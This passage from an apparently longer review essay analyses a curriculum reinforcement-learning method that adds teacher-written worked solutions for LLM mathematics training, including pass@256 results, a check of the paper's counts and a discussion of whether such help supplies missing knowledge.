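### Adding a few worked solutions

*h1* and RACES build harder problems from ones the model can often solve. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* deals with ordinary mathematics problems that the model fails, and gets training started with help from a teacher model. The procedure has three rounds, each with these steps:

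1. The model makes up to 256 attempts at every training problem, with three random seeds. The researchers sort the problems by how many attempts the first success took.
2. A teacher model writes worked solutions to between 20 and 43 problems near the limit, some solved only after more than 32 attempts and some not solved at all. The model trains to imitate them.
3. The model trains with GRPO on a chosen range of difficulty.

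The range of problems doesn't always move from easy to hard. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct began with only the unsolved problems and finished with the full range.

Averaged over five models and three mathematics benchmarks, pass@256 rose by 9.8 percentage points, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5. On AIME 2024, the pass@256 scores were:

| Model | Before training | Ordinary RLVR | With curriculum and teacher |
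|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 46.7% | 50.0% | 60.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 40.0% | 26.7% | 52.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 23.3% | 36.7% | 50.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 53.3% | 36.7% | 60.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 16.7% | 13.3% | 20.0% |

Across the five models, the paper counts 538 cases in which a starting model failed a test problem in all 256 attempts. The trained models solved 226 of these. Total failures fell only to 350, which implies that the trained models also failed in 38 cases where the starting models had succeeded. The gains exceed the losses by far more than luck would produce. Wu and colleagues found the reverse for ordinary RLVR, with more losses than gains.

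The exact counts are uncertain because they don't match the paper's own scores. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the reported count is 86 unsolved problems before training, but the pass@256 scores imply 53. The direction of the result is the same either way, but the scores imply that this model's unsolved problems fell only from 53 to 42.

A larger doubt is whether the starting models' low scores reflect their mathematical ability. The last model in the table was distilled from a version of DeepSeek-R1 and should be good at competition mathematics, yet within 256 attempts it solved far fewer AIME problems than the older Qwen2.5 models. A length limit or a problem with the answer format would explain this, and a few short worked solutions ending in a boxed answer would then be an effective fix. Consistent with this, ordinary RLVR raised Qwen3-8B's pass@256 on AIME 2025 from 12.2% to 36.7%, slightly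 above the 33.3% reached with the full method.

The experiment also can't show which part of the method produced the gains, because it compares only the starting model, ordinary RLVR and the complete procedure. Finding out would require two more runs, one that trains the model to imitate the teacher's solutions without reinforcement learning and one that keeps the same choice of problems but removes the teacher.

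### Does the help supply the missing knowledge?

A defender of the sharpening view can accept all of these gains but argue that the experimenters supplied the missing knowledge through the teacher's solutions, the partial credit or the easier problems, and that reinforcement learning only made the model use it reliably. How strong this objection is depends on which kind of help the model received.

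It applies most directly to the teacher. Worked solutions contain steps that the model may never have written itself, and the earlier comparisons with distillation showed that imitating a stronger model can expand what a model solves. There were few solutions (103 over three rounds for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct) and none were for the test problems, so the model must have generalised, but it could have done so from imitation alone.

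Partial credit conveys much less. A score on 20 test cases measures how close a program came to passing them all, but it doesn't show the model a better program. The score does provide information about the solution that a pass/fail reward would not have provided, and the HAS experiment suggests that the model needed it. But the model itself wrote every program that training reinforced, including the first correct one.

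When the experimenters used easier problems, they gave the model no part of any solution and kept the same pass-or-fail reward throughout. They did contribute some knowledge by choosing problems that exercise the right skill, as the contrast between REGEX and COMPR shows. For star graphs, they did not need to choose, because including every available size worked. It is hard to say that the experimenters supplied the resulting ability, unless all practice counts as supplying knowledge.

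The objection is right about the narrower case of training on an unsolved task alone. With a pass/fail reward and nothing easier to practise on, the success rate stayed at zero for both the large star graphs and HAS, and more sophisticated algorithms didn't change this for the graphs. This limits what the method can do outside generated puzzles. Changing a setting can make a graph smaller, but an open research problem may have no easier version that exercises the same skill. Sun and colleagues warn that a natural progression doesn't always exist.

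None of these experiments trained a model by rejection fine-tuning on the same helpful mixture of problems. If a model that imitated only its own correct answers to the five-by-five graphs also learned the ten-by-ten ones, the choice of problems and the repeated sampling would explain the result, and GRPO's use of failures would be unnecessary. A similar experiment could test partial credit by having the model imitate the best program in each group, even when none passes every test.
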